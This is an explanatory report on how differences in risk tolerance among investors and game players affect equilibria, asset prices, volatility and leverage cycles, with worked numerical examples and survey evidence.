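# How Differences in Risk Tolerance Can Destabilise Markets and Games

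## What risk attitudes are and what counts as a destabilised outcome

Risk attitude is how a decision-maker ranks a gamble against a sure amount equal to the gamble's average payoff. Someone who prefers the sure amount is risk-averse, someone with no preference is risk-neutral, and someone who prefers the gamble is risk-seeking. Risk tolerance is the inverse of risk aversion, so a person with higher risk tolerance takes on more risk for the same expected reward. These ideas come from economics but apply to anything that chooses under uncertainty, including a fund, a player in a game or a trading program.

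People with different risk attitudes meet in markets and games, and often everyone gains from the difference. A cautious household sells some of its shares to a bolder one, and each ends up with an amount of risk it can accept. But a few very risk-tolerant participants may change prices, or change which strategies succeed, for people who never wanted to gamble. This happens in some economic models, and the reverse happens in others. Comparing these models requires a precise way to describe risk attitudes and a definition of damage.

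### Utility, curvature and certainty equivalents

Risk attitudes are usually described with a utility function u(w), which assigns a number to each amount of money w. Expected-utility theory assumes that people rank gambles by the average of those numbers. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the graph of u bends downward. Winning $50 then adds less utility than losing $50 takes away, so the person turns down a fair bet. The standard measure of the bend is −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) credits this measure to an earlier paper by John Pratt.

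A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its certainty equivalent is the sure sum that its holder values as much as the ticket. For a risk-neutral agent, with u(w) = w, that is the average payout, $50. A risk-averse agent with u(w) = √w gets utility 10 from heads and 0 from tails, an average of 5, so the certainty equivalent is $25, which also gives utility 5. A risk-seeking agent with u(w) = w² gets an average utility of 5,000, so the certainty equivalent is √5,000, or about $70.71. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* calls the $25 difference between the average payout and the risk-averse agent's certainty equivalent a risk premium. From here on, this report uses the term as it is used in work on markets, to mean the expected return on a risky asset minus the return on a safe one.

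All this assumes that the agents own nothing else. Put $10,000 in the square-root agent's bank account and the same ticket is worth $49.94 to her, because the curve is nearly straight over so short a stretch. So one also has to say how caution changes with wealth, and three formulas cover most of the literature:

- Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(w) = w^(1 − 1/θ) / (1 − 1/θ), where θ is relative risk tolerance and 1/θ is relative risk aversion. At θ = 1 the formula becomes log w.
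- Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA): u(w) = −e^(−αw), where α is absolute risk aversion.
- The entropic risk measure: V(Z) = (1/β) · log E[e^(βZ)], where Z is the random payoff and E takes the average over outcomes. At β = 0 it is the plain average.

As her wealth grows, a CRRA investor keeps the same share of it at risk, while a CARA investor keeps the same number of dollars at risk. The square-root agent is a CRRA investor with θ = 2. The entropic measure is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent, with β replacing −α, but unlike the CARA line above, it also covers people who like risk. Under this measure, the $100 ticket is worth $28.31 when β = −0.02 and $71.69 when β = 0.02, whatever else the holder owns. The value approaches the worst outcome as β goes to −∞ and the best outcome as β goes to +∞.

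Throughout this report, a positive β means risk-seeking, following the convention in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026). Many papers use the opposite sign, including *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026). β also depends on the unit of payoff. A value of 2 per dollar is mild in a game played for pennies but extreme in one played for thousands of dollars.

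Another measure, conditional value at risk, is the average payoff in the bad tail, meaning a given worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) also calls it expected shortfall. Designers of learning software use measures like these to build a risk-sensitive objective, a goal that depends on the spread or tails of outcomes as well as their average. *R2L* (2025), a paper on making such software reliable, describes this approach as a complement to maximising the average alone.

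### How much people differ

In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997) measured risk tolerance with a question about jobs in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that began in 1992 with people aged 51 to 61 and their spouses. Respondents imagined being their family's only earner, in a job that guaranteed their current income for life. Interviewers asked whether they would leave it for a job with a 50–50 chance of either doubling that income or cutting it by a third. They then offered those who said yes a riskier gamble, with a cut of one half, and those who said no a milder one, with a cut of one fifth.

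The CRRA formula turns the answers into numbers. At θ = 0.5 utility is −1/w. Doubled income then gives −1/2 and two-thirds of income gives −3/2, which average to −1, exactly the utility of staying put. Someone on the fence about the one-third cut therefore has a risk tolerance of 0.5. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008), in *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, tabulated 11,592 answers from the 1992 round:

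| Answers | Implied risk tolerance θ | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Refused even a one-fifth cut | below 0.27 | 64.6% |
| Accepted one fifth, refused one third | 0.27 to 0.50 | 11.6% |
| Accepted one third, refused one half | 0.50 to 1.00 | 10.9% |
| Accepted one half | above 1.00 | 12.9% |

Nearly two-thirds of these people turned down a job with an average income 40 percent above their own, while about one in eight would have risked half their income on a coin toss. Barsky and colleagues found that more risk-tolerant respondents were more likely to smoke, drink, go without insurance and hold stocks rather than Treasury bills, though measured tolerance explained only a small fraction of the variation in any of these behaviours.

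The table overstates the spread in risk tolerance because the answers are noisy. Of the 693 people who answered in both 1992 and 1994, almost half landed in a different category the second time. Kimball and colleagues treated each person's true tolerance as fixed and counted the changes as error, which cut the standard deviation of log risk tolerance from 1.76 to 0.73. If log tolerance follows a bell curve, as they assume, the correction reduces the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th from about 90 to about 6.5. If some people's tolerance really did change in those two years, the correction is too large.

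Household portfolios suggest that risk aversion varies even less. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) used Swedish registry data on 298,646 households from 1999 to 2007, sorted into 4,264 groups by education, income risk, birth cohort, initial wealth and initial portfolio. It estimated each group's preferences by fitting a model of lifetime saving to the group's wealth and share of risky assets in each year. Median relative risk aversion was 7.50, with a standard deviation of 0.97, and the middle 80% of households lay between 6.5 and 9. The noise-corrected American figures imply a range of roughly 2.5 to 16 for the middle 80%.

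Part of that difference comes from the method. Estimating one number per group averages out unusual individuals, and the Swedish sample excludes households with no risky financial assets outside their retirement accounts, who may well be the most cautious. In *Heterogeneous Households under Uncertainty*, Veronesi (2019) sees a consensus in the wider literature that some households are extremely risk-averse and others close to risk-neutral. That seems right about the extremes, but most ordinary savers are probably more alike than raw survey answers suggest.

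Whether bold participants destabilise anything depends on the extremes of risk tolerance, where the evidence is thin. Later rounds of the American survey added a job with a possible cut of three quarters, and between 4 and 7 percent of respondents accepted even that. But the job still paid 12.5 percent more on average, so a risk-neutral person would also have taken it, and nobody had an opportunity to reveal a taste for risk as such. In most models of asset markets, a risk-tolerant investor is likewise just less averse than the rest, whereas a positive β describes someone who would pay to gamble. The survey samples also don't single out professional traders, let alone language models. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measure the risk preferences of language models.

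### What only looks like risk tolerance

A trader who borrows to buy a volatile asset may be optimistic about its return rather than tolerant of risk. Under a textbook rule, a CRRA investor with no other income puts a share of her wealth into the risky asset equal to about her risk tolerance, θ, times the asset's risk premium, divided by the variance of its return. Calvet and colleagues assume a premium of 3.5 percent a year and a standard deviation of 13.3 percent, which makes the ratio of premium to variance about 2. An investor with θ = 0.5 then puts all her wealth into the asset, and one with θ = 1 wants twice her wealth in it and has to borrow. But an investor with θ = 0.5 who believes the premium is 7 percent also wants twice her wealth in it, so an investor's holdings alone are not enough to separate her risk tolerance from her optimism.

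Calvet and colleagues had no data on beliefs, so they tested indirectly whether differences in beliefs could explain the differences in estimated risk aversion. The spread of estimated risk aversion did not shrink when they let households expect different returns. The model also fitted far worse when they gave every household the same preferences and let only beliefs about reward per unit of risk vary. This is decent evidence that preferences differ among Swedish savers, but it doesn't show the same for speculators during a boom, when optimism is the obvious alternative explanation for risk-taking.

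Access to credit also makes it harder to infer risk tolerance from an investor's position. If the investor with θ = 1 cannot borrow, her position is limited to 100 percent of her wealth, the same as that of the investor with half her tolerance. If she can borrow, her position doubles, although her attitude to risk has not changed.

Some people take bad gambles because others bear the losses. Consider a trade that wins $40 or loses $60 with equal chances, for an average loss of $10. A risk-neutral person trading her own money would refuse it. Suppose instead that she has put in $20 of the $60 at stake and borrowed the rest from a lender who has no claim on her other property. This is limited liability: she can win $40 but lose only $20, so she expects to gain $10 and the lender expects to lose $20. Or suppose that she manages the money for a fee of one fifth of any profit and bears no part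 of a loss. She then gets $8 or nothing, so she would accept the trade however risk-averse she was.

The remedies therefore differ. Making the trader put up more of her own money removes the incentive to take risks that limited liability creates, but it doesn't change a real appetite for risk. Large trading failures usually have several of these causes, so they are hard to use as evidence about risk tolerance alone. A model can isolate risk tolerance by holding everything else fixed. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, the agents face the same payoffs and odds and differ only in β.

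### What would count as destabilised

A destabilised outcome can mean three different things. The first is a shifted equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing only her own action or, in a market, in which demand equals supply. It shifts if a population with mixed risk attitudes settles on different actions or prices than a more uniform one would. The second is larger swings or crashes, in which prices move further on the same news. The third is a loss for moderate participants, those whose risk tolerance is near the middle of the population. Each can occur without the others, and each needs a stated point of comparison.

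In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, players meet in random pairs and choose A or B. Two players who both choose A get 4 each, and two who both choose B get 2 each. If the choices differ, the A player gets 0 and the B player gets 3. Everyone choosing A is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that pays everyone most. Everyone choosing B is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice when the other player is hard to predict. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either, B averages 2.5 and A averages 2. If 30 percent of the players are risk-seeking (β = 2) and 70 percent are risk-averse (β = −0.5), a third equilibrium appears, in which the risk-seeking players choose A, the risk-averse players choose B, and nobody wants to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, lower than when everyone chooses A (4) or everyone chooses B (2).

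Every player does worse in the split than if everyone played A. Compared with everyone playing B, the safe equilibrium, the average payoff is lower, yet both groups prefer the split. The cautious majority average 2.3 instead of 2. The risk-seekers average only 1.2, but they like long shots, and by the entropic formula they value their position at about 3.4. Whether the split is a welfare loss relative to everyone playing B depends on whether one counts money or certainty equivalents.

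Volatile prices call for the same care, because some volatility is a by-product of useful trade. In Veronesi's model, greater uncertainty about economic growth leads risk-tolerant households to buy shares from cautious ones, and trading volume, share prices and volatility all rise without anyone making a mistake. Volatility can also rise because prices have become more informative about what assets are worth. *Volatility and Informativeness* (Dávila and Parlatore, 2023) shows that volatility and informativeness can move together or in opposite directions. They move in opposite directions for most of the American stocks in its sample, which covers 1963 to 2017, so higher volatility probably accompanies less informative prices more often than more informative ones.

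Even an unjustified price move is primarily a transfer between buyers and sellers. *Asset-Price Redistribution* (Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) calculates who gains when an asset's price departs from a baseline while its dividends stay the same. For small departures, a person's gain is the amount she sells each year times that year's departure, discounted to the present and summed over all years. If a share trades $5 too high, someone who sells ten shares gains $50 and the buyer loses $50. Someone who holds a thousand shares and never trades gains nothing, because her dividends are unchanged. In Norwegian records for 1994 to 2019, a period of steeply rising valuations, the estimated average welfare gain was 0.0 percent of total wealth. Individual results ranged from a loss of 30 percent at the 1st percentile to a gain of 27 percent at the 99th.

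So a boom or a crash can badly hurt moderate participants who are on the losing side of the trades, while others gain what they lose. The group as a whole loses only if something else also goes wrong. Fagereng and colleagues point out that gains and losses stop summing to zero when people cannot insure against price moves, or when the price of an asset determines how much its owner may borrow. A household that plans to hold its shares for twenty years can ignore a bad month. But if it has borrowed against them and the lender demands repayment that month, it may have to sell when the price is low. This forced selling can push the price down further for the next borrower.

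## Theory: asset prices when investors differ in risk tolerance

Most theory on mixed risk attitudes starts from a frictionless market, in which anyone can borrow at the going interest rate, every borrower repays, and nobody has to sell because a lender demands repayment. Even in such a market, one very risk-tolerant investor changes the price everyone else faces, which helps some moderate investors and hurts others.

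### One bold investor in a small market

Ten investors own one share each. Next period every share pays the same uncertain amount, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 20, and then the market closes. Loans carry no interest. The investors have CARA preferences and the payoff is normally distributed, so the certainty equivalent of a holding is its average payoff minus its variance divided by 2T, where T is absolute risk tolerance, the inverse of α. A holding of x shares has a variance of 20x², so the deduction for risk grows faster than the holding. At a price P, an investor therefore wants x = T × (100 − P) / 20 shares.

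If everyone has T = 1, the ten investors together want exactly ten shares at a price of 80. The discount of 20 below the average payoff is their reward for bearing risk. The price is 100 − 200 / ΣT, so it depends only on the sum of the investors' tolerances. Tran and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Behavior of Savings and Asset Prices*, take this adding-up rule from a 1968 paper by Robert Wilson and apply it to much more general markets. If one investor's tolerance rises to 11, the sum doubles from 10 to 20, so the discount halves and the price rises to 90. That investor ends up with 5.5 shares and the other nine with half a share each.

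Those nine are better off. When the price was 80, each held a share worth 90 to her. That is the average payoff of 100 minus a risk charge of 10. Now she sells half of the share for 45 and keeps the other half, which is worth 47.5 to her, for a total of 92.5.

Suppose instead that the nine arrive with cash and no shares, because a retiring generation is selling all ten. At a price of 80, each buys one share and comes out 10 ahead. At 90, each buys half a share and comes out 2.5 ahead. The higher price leaves the nine worse off by 67.5 in total and the sellers better off by 100. The sellers could compensate the nine in full, but nothing in the market makes them do so. A moderate who starts with e shares gains 10e − 7.5 from her neighbour's boldness, so she loses if she starts with less than three quarters of a share.

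The bold investor therefore raises the share price without making it less stable. If bad news cuts the average payoff by 5, the price falls by 5 with or without her. If the variance rises from 20 to 30, the price falls by 10 in the uniform market but by only 5 in the market with her, because she absorbs much of the extra risk. The market does come to depend on her. If she left, the other nine investors would have to hold all ten shares, and the price would drop from 90 to about 78. But losses never drive her out, because a CARA investor wants the same number of shares after a loss as before.

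### How a fall in prices moves wealth to the cautious

A CRRA investor wants less stock when she is poorer, so losses do affect her demand. Suppose two such investors, with relative risk aversion of 1 and 4, have wealth of 100 each and together own the whole stock market, worth 200. Both are myopic, meaning they look only one period ahead. Each follows the textbook rule from the previous section and puts a share of her wealth in stock equal to the risk premium divided by the product of the variance of returns and her risk aversion. For the two to hold all the stock, the ratio of premium to variance has to be 1.6. The bold investor then puts 160 percent of her wealth into stock, borrowing 60 from the cautious one, who puts 40 percent of hers into stock.

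Bad news now cuts the stock's value by 20 percent. The bold investor's stock falls from 160 to 128, and she still owes 60, which leaves her with 68. The cautious investor has 32 in stock and is owed 60, for a total of 92. The bold investor's share of total wealth has dropped from 50 to 42.5 percent.

At the old premium, the bold investor would want to hold 108.8 in stock and would try to sell 19.2. The cautious investor would want 36.8 and would buy only 4.8, leaving stock worth 14.4 without a buyer. For the two to hold all the stock, the ratio of premium to variance has to rise from 1.6 to about 1.76, an increase of about 10 percent. If expected dividends, variance and the interest rate do not change, only a lower price can provide that extra return, so the price falls by more than the news alone would justify. This second fall again hits the bold investor harder, which lowers the price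 a little further.

A 20 percent rise has the opposite effect. The bold investor's wealth share climbs to 55 percent, the required premium drops by about 6 percent and the price rises further. The premium changes because wealth has shifted between the investors, not because either has changed her attitude to risk or misjudged anything. If both had a risk aversion of 1.6, the premium would start at the same level and stay there.

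A moderate investor takes the other side of these trades. A third investor with a risk aversion of 1.6, and too little money to affect the price, at first holds exactly her own wealth in stock. After the fall she wants to hold 110 percent of her wealth in stock, so she borrows, and after the rise she wants to hold 94 percent, so she lends. Veronesi finds the same switch in a full model with a continuous range of investors, where someone with a risk tolerance of 1 borrows when output is low and lends when it is high. Such an investor buys when the reward for risk has risen, so the swings are partly an opportunity for her.

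How much the mechanism matters depends on how far apart people are. Here is the same exercise with the ranges that the previous section reported for the middle 80 percent of Swedish and American households:

| Risk aversion of the two investors | Share of wealth in stock | Bold investor's wealth share after a 20% fall | Rise in required premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 160% and 40% | 42.5% | 9.9% |
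| 6.5 and 9 (Sweden) | 116% and 84% | 48.0% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 and 16 (United States) | 173% and 27% | 40.9% | 15.4% |

The effect nearly vanishes with the Swedish spread, but with the American spread it is larger than in the original example. Both rows put every investor at one end of the range or the other, so they overstate the effect for a population with most people in the middle. However, household data may miss the most risk-tolerant professional investors, and so understate the effect.

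### Whether differences raise volatility

The two-investor example holds the interest rate fixed. If the rate instead fell by as much as the premium rose, investors would require the same total return on stock as before, and the second fall in the share price would not happen. In full models, people plan their spending over many years, and their choices determine both the interest rate and the share price.

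The wealth shift still occurs in these models. *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2007) credits Bernard Dumas, who solved a two-person economy numerically in 1989, with the finding that bad news moves wealth from less to more risk-averse investors and raises the reward per unit of risk. Veronesi adds that a wider spread of risk tolerance around the same mean makes this reward higher when output is low and lower when output is high, provided growth is strong enough relative to its uncertainty. The models predict different effects on the volatility of share prices.

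Kogan and Uppal (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Portfolio Policies in Partial and General Equilibrium Economies*, find that volatility rises with the spread of risk aversion. For CRRA investors whose risk aversion is close to 1, they derive a formula:

stock volatility = dividend volatility × (1 + A × V)

V is the variance of risk aversion across investors, weighted by their wealth. A is the long-run growth rate of dividends divided by the rate at which investors discount the future. If A is 1 and risk aversion has a standard deviation of 0.3, stock is 9 percent more volatile than its dividends. The gap in the data is much larger. Tran and Zeckhauser report a standard deviation of 17.6 percent a year for American share returns between 1970 and 1998, against 0.9 percent for consumption growth, which these models use in place of dividend growth. The formula is accurate only for small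 differences between investors, so it does not limit how much volatility large differences could add. When Kogan and Uppal used a computer to solve cases with two investors whose risk aversion differed more, volatility still tended to rise with the difference.

It is worth seeing where the increase comes from, because it is not where the two-investor example suggests. When bad news moves wealth towards cautious people, the return that investors require on stock changes for three reasons:

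- The risk premium rises.
- Cautious people save more against bad times, which lowers the interest rate.
- Under CRRA preferences, a person who dislikes risk also dislikes uneven spending over time. In a growing economy, such people want to spend some of their future income now, and their wish to borrow raises the interest rate.

In Kogan and Uppal's formulas, the first two changes cancel, leaving only the third. The extra volatility therefore depends on dividends being expected to grow. If they were expected to shrink, differences in risk aversion would make prices less volatile.

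Veronesi's model shows the same dependence without requiring risk aversion to be near 1. In this model, the ratio of stock volatility to dividend volatility equals 1 plus the market's current risk aversion minus its average future risk aversion. The average gives most weight to the times and circumstances in which dividends have the highest present value. In a fast-growing economy, wealth drifts towards bold investors, so future risk aversion is lower than today's and the ratio exceeds 1. If growth is weak and uncertain, bad times can carry so much weight in the average that the ratio falls below 1, making share prices less volatile than they would be if everyone had the same preferences. This happens when good news raises the interest rate enough to hold share prices back.

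Tran and Zeckhauser discuss a condition, due to Harjoat Bhamra and Raman Uppal, that guarantees extra volatility in a market with two CRRA types. The condition is that the market's precautionary saving motive is less than 1 + (growth rate / variance of growth). For a single CRRA investor, the strength of this motive is her risk aversion plus 1. To see whether the condition is realistic, take growth of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percent, which gives a limit of 51. In a market of investors with risk aversion of 1 and 4, the motive never exceeds 5, so on these numbers mixing them makes prices more volatile.

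However, the same type of model needs a saving motive of about 100 to produce interest rates as low as those observed. Higher volatility is therefore no longer guaranteed in a model that gets interest rates right, though it may still occur, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Mixing investors also strengthens the saving motive. In Tran and Zeckhauser's example with risk aversion of 0.1 and 10, the market's motive reaches about 30, while neither investor's own exceeds 11, because uncertainty about who will own what adds to it. Tran and Zeckhauser conclude that when models of this type produce a realistically low interest rate, that rate usually swings far too much. The plain CRRA models are therefore useful for showing how the mechanism works but are a poor guide to its size.

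Two other papers loosen the link between risk and saving. Chan and Kogan (2000), in *Catching Up with the Joneses*, assume that people care about their consumption relative to a slow-moving average of the whole economy's past consumption. They fitted two versions of the model to more than a century of American data, one in which everyone has a risk aversion of 9.27 and one with a mix of 1 and 20. In the uniform version, the reward per unit of risk is constant and volatility rises when share prices rise, the opposite of the historical pattern. In the mixed version, a fall in prices raises the reward and usually volatility too, and the reward can differ from its long-run average by a factor of two. This happens even though the less risk-averse people hold only a fairly small fraction of total wealth. Because both versions were fitted to the same average volatility, comparing them can show when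 markets are turbulent, but not whether mixed attitudes make them more turbulent on average.

Gârleanu and Panageas separate two traits that CRRA ties together, risk aversion and the willingness to shift spending over time. If people differ only in the second, stock volatility is constant and the same as in a uniform economy, because people with the same risk aversion hold the same share of their wealth in stock and price changes do not redistribute wealth between them. Price changes redistribute wealth only when people differ in risk aversion, and differences in the other trait then change the strength of the effect. In some of their examples, a mixed population demands more reward per unit of risk than an entirely cautious one.

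### Why larger swings need not harm anyone

Even if differences in risk tolerance make prices more volatile, economists who work with frictionless models have a good argument that this volatility is not harmful, because the trades behind it are insurance. Longstaff and Wang, in *Asset Pricing and the Credit Market*, compare the bold investor's borrowed position to a call option on the economy, which she buys from more cautious investors and which pays off in good times.

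In the two-investor market, the bold investor lost 32 percent of her wealth in the 20 percent fall, and the cautious one lost 8 percent. If they had never traded, each would have lost 20 percent. The further fall in price reduces the cautious investor's protection, but she would lose 20 percent only if the total fall reached 50 percent. In exchange for this protection, she gives up most of the gain when prices rise. She wanted this trade, and as a by-product it makes the share price more volatile.

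In these models, dividends are the same whoever owns the shares, so a crash destroys no output. Chan and Kogan show that the market's division of consumption is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division could help one person without hurting another. A boom lets bold investors pull ahead, but Tran and Zeckhauser note that no risk-averse person's consumption falls when total output rises. In Veronesi's model, a growing fraction of households sees its share of consumption shrink as the economy expands, but these households do not become poorer.

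Tran and Zeckhauser also argue that people must be better off in a mixed market than in a uniform one, since anyone could recreate the uniform one by refusing to trade. This holds for people who start with the same mix of assets, as the ten shareholders did, but not for the nine newcomers who arrived with cash. Buying at 90 is better for the newcomers than refusing to trade, but they would have done better still among neighbours as cautious as themselves. Efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that moderate participants will be better off with a bold neighbour than with a timid one.

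Santos and Veronesi (2016), in *Habits and Leverage*, take the defence further and question whether the bold investors' selling moves prices at all. In their model everyone becomes more risk-averse in a recession, some people more than others. The more tolerant borrow in good times to buy stock and sell it as prices drop, which looks like a fire sale. Their debt shrinks relative to output but grows relative to their own wealth, because their wealth falls faster. Similarly, in the two-investor market, the bold investor cuts her debt from 60 to about 52 after the first fall, but it rises from 60 to 76 percent of what she owns.

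In Santos and Veronesi's model, the share price does not depend on how wealth or preferences are distributed. It would follow the same path if all investors were identical and never traded. A recession makes everyone more cautious, which both lowers the price and leads indebted investors to sell, but neither the selling nor the price fall causes the other. Indebted investors selling during a crash is therefore weak evidence that they made it worse.

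The result depends on preferences chosen so that individual differences cancel out in the aggregate. They don't cancel in Chan and Kogan's model or in Kogan and Uppal's, where a uniform population would produce different prices. Santos and Veronesi therefore show that heavy selling can be harmless, but they don't show, or claim to show, that it was harmless in any actual crash. They accept that market frictions may matter, and argue that because frictions and efficient risk sharing have effects in the same direction, anyone measuring one has to control for the other.

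The efficiency argument also assumes that borrowers always repay their debts. In Santos and Veronesi's model, bold investors can do so because they sell steadily as their losses mount. In the two-investor market, where nobody can trade while prices fall, a drop of more than 62.5 percent would leave the bold investor unable to repay her debt of 60. A lender who foresaw this would limit the loan. Such a limit can make prices steadier, as it does in Kogan and Uppal's model, because smaller bets move less wealth when the news is bad. The limit in their model has this effect even though it is a fixed proportion of each investor's wealth, so the sum she may borrow shrinks as prices fall.

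## Theory: borrowing, collateral and forced selling

The bold investors in the previous section borrowed on a promise to repay, which they always kept. Most real lenders want collateral, an asset they may seize and sell if the borrower fails to pay. Someone who buys a $100 asset with an $80 loan against it has a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent and must put up the other $20, called the margin, herself. How much a bold investor can buy then depends on the asset's price and on how far lenders think it might fall. If the price drops or lenders become more fearful, she may have to sell just when she would rather buy.

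### The leverage cycle in numbers

In *The Leverage Cycle, Credit Surfaces, & Central Banking*, Geanakoplos describes what he calls the leverage cycle, in which easy borrowing raises asset prices and tight borrowing lowers them. His main example has three dates and two assets, cash and a risky asset. News arrives at the second and third dates. The risky asset pays 1 at the end, or 0.2 if the news is bad both times. There are many investors, and each starts with one unit of each asset. They are all risk-neutral and differ only in how likely they think good news is, with beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Nobody can bet against the risky asset by selling borrowed units of it (short selling).

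At the first date, the most optimistic people borrow to buy the asset. Lenders will advance 0.69 per unit at no interest, because each unit will be worth at least that much at the next date, even after bad news. At a price of 0.95, a buyer needs 0.26 of her own cash per unit, so the most optimistic 13 percent of people can buy everything. The least optimistic of these buyers, who puts the chance of good news at 87 percent, sets the price.

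Then bad news arrives and the price falls to 0.69. The buyers owe 0.69 on each unit, so they have nothing left. Because the asset could now be worth only 0.2 at the next date, lenders will lend no more than 0.2 per unit. New buyers need 0.49 of their own cash for each unit, and the whole supply is sold only if everyone with beliefs between 61 and 87 percent buys. The least optimistic of these buyers values the asset at 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.2, or 0.69, which sets the price.

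| | At the start | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Largest safe loan per unit | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 73% | 29% |
| Belief of the buyer who sets the price | 87% | 61% |
| Interest on a loan for the full price | 5.7% | 44% |

Nobody takes the loan in the last row, but it shows how much credit has tightened while the safe interest rate has stayed at zero. Geanakoplos, in *Managing The Leverage Cycle*, reports a larger swing for risky American mortgage securities. In 2006 buyers held securities worth, on average, 16 times the money they had put in themselves. After the crash, the figure was less than 1.2 times.

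The person who set the first price thought the asset was worth about 0.99 before the news and 0.90 after it, a drop of 9 points, but the price fell by 26 points. Geanakoplos attributes the other two thirds of the fall to the change in who sets the price. Nobody in the crowd thinks the news justifies a fall of more than 20 points.

Everyone foresees that prices could crash. A person who puts the chance of good news at 86 percent thinks the asset is worth 0.98 but still refuses to pay 0.95, because her cash will earn more if prices collapse. There are too few people like her to prevent the collapse. The first buyers could avoid having to sell by taking a loan that ran to the last date, but lenders would advance only 0.2 on it, the asset's worst final payoff. The buyers prefer a bigger, shorter loan and accept the risk of being forced to sell.

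### How much of the crash comes from borrowing

Geanakoplos argues that borrowing makes the high higher and the low lower than they would otherwise be. His example bears out only the first half. Solving it again under two other sets of rules gives these prices:

| Rules | Price at the start | Price after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Loans against collateral | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| No loans at all | 0.83 | 0.64 |
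| Frictionless market, with bets in either direction | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Without loans, 45 percent of investors are needed to buy the whole supply, so someone with a middling belief sets the price. Bad news changes the beliefs of people in the middle the most, and the price drops by about 0.20. Borrowing therefore makes the fall only about a quarter larger. In the frictionless market, pessimists can bet against the asset, which lowers the starting price, and the fall is about as large as when investors borrow against collateral.

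So the example is better evidence that collateral inflates the peak price than that it deepens the crash. Geanakoplos reasons that anyone who wants to borrow and bet on good news has to own the asset first, so people pay extra for its use as collateral. *Endogenous Collateral Constraints and the Leverage Cycle* (Fostel and Geanakoplos, 2014) likewise explains how leverage tends to raise prices and create bubbles.

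Moderate participants do not obviously lose when loans are available. Someone who thinks good news is 50 percent likely sells her unit for 0.95, compared with 0.83 without loans. Fairly optimistic participants, who put the chance of good news between roughly 65 and 93 percent, are worse off by their own beliefs because they could have bought at 0.83 without loans. Similarly, in the ten-share market of the previous section, a bold neighbour helped people with shares to sell and hurt people who wanted to buy.

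### From optimism to risk tolerance

The argument so far concerns differences in belief, but much of it also applies to differences in risk tolerance, which Geanakoplos puts first in his list of what separates an asset's natural buyers from the public. Suppose everyone agrees that an asset has even odds of paying 1 or 0.2. A risk-neutral investor values it at 0.60. Another investor has log utility, and her other income is half as large in the bad case. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, so she values a small holding at about 0.47 per unit. A risk-neutral pessimist who put the chance of the good outcome at one in three would value it the same. Greater uncertainty also widens the gap between the valuations of risk-tolerant and cautious investors, much as it increases disagreement in the original example.

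The wipe-out is harder to reproduce with differences in risk tolerance alone. A CRRA investor with no other income never chooses a position that she knows could leave her with nothing, because an extra dollar would then be infinitely valuable to her. She therefore borrows less than Geanakoplos's buyers and still has some money after the bad news. For her to go bankrupt, prices would have to fall further than anyone had allowed for. Risk-neutral or risk-seeking investors could go bankrupt without such a fall, but most surveyed households are far from risk-neutral.

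### The cost that each borrower ignores

Suppose a hundred funds each own assets worth 1,000 and owe 800, the most their lenders allow at a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent. Bad news cuts the price by 5 percent. Each fund now owes 800 against assets worth 950, and to get back to 80 percent it has to sell assets worth 200, more than a fifth of its holding. Each further fall of 10 in the value of its original holding forces it to sell another 40.

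Now suppose that one fund's sale of 200 lowers the price by a hundredth of a percent. The other 99 funds then have to sell about 40 more in total. When a fund decides how much to borrow, it considers its own risk of having to sell in a bad market, but it has no reason to count the 40 that other funds would have to sell. Because of this fire-sale externality, every fund borrows more than it would if all of them could agree on a limit.

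In a frictionless market, the same price fall would only move money from sellers to buyers. A fund that still wanted the asset could keep it, because no lender would be checking its value against a loan. When assets are collateral, a lower price also leaves other owners unable to keep theirs, and the assets pass to people who value them less or can do less with them.

Seizing collateral can also destroy value. Geanakoplos describes a $160,000 mortgage on a house worth $100,000. If the owner defaults, the lender will probably recover about $40,000, because eviction takes 18 months, during which nobody pays the taxes or repairs the house, and vandals often damage it further. He also lists other costs, including building projects that look ridiculous once the boom ends and harm to risk-averse third parties who never borrowed. None of these costs appears in his three-date example, where the asset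 pays the same whoever owns it. The case for limiting leverage depends on how large these costs are.

People normally buy more of an asset when it gets cheaper, but heavy debt can reverse this. If the people who want the asset most are deep in debt, a lower price makes them so much poorer that they sell, and total demand may fall. Geanakoplos reports, from work with Yaniv Ben-Ami, that enough debt of this kind produces more than one equilibrium price, in which case the market can crash merely because people expect it to.

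### When everyone turns cautious together

A spiral of this kind can happen even without bold borrowers. Banks and funds often limit their risk using value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. Suppose a bank has capital of 100 and must keep its value at risk no higher than its capital. If value at risk is 5 cents per dollar of assets, the bank can hold assets of 2,000. A 1 percent fall in prices then costs it 20, leaving assets of 1,980 and capital of 80. That capital supports only 1,600 of assets, so the bank has to sell 380. If the fall also makes markets look more volatile, and value at risk rises to 6.25 cents, the limit drops to 1,280 and the bank has to sell 700. These sales lower prices and raise volatility again, both for this bank and for every other bank with the same rule.

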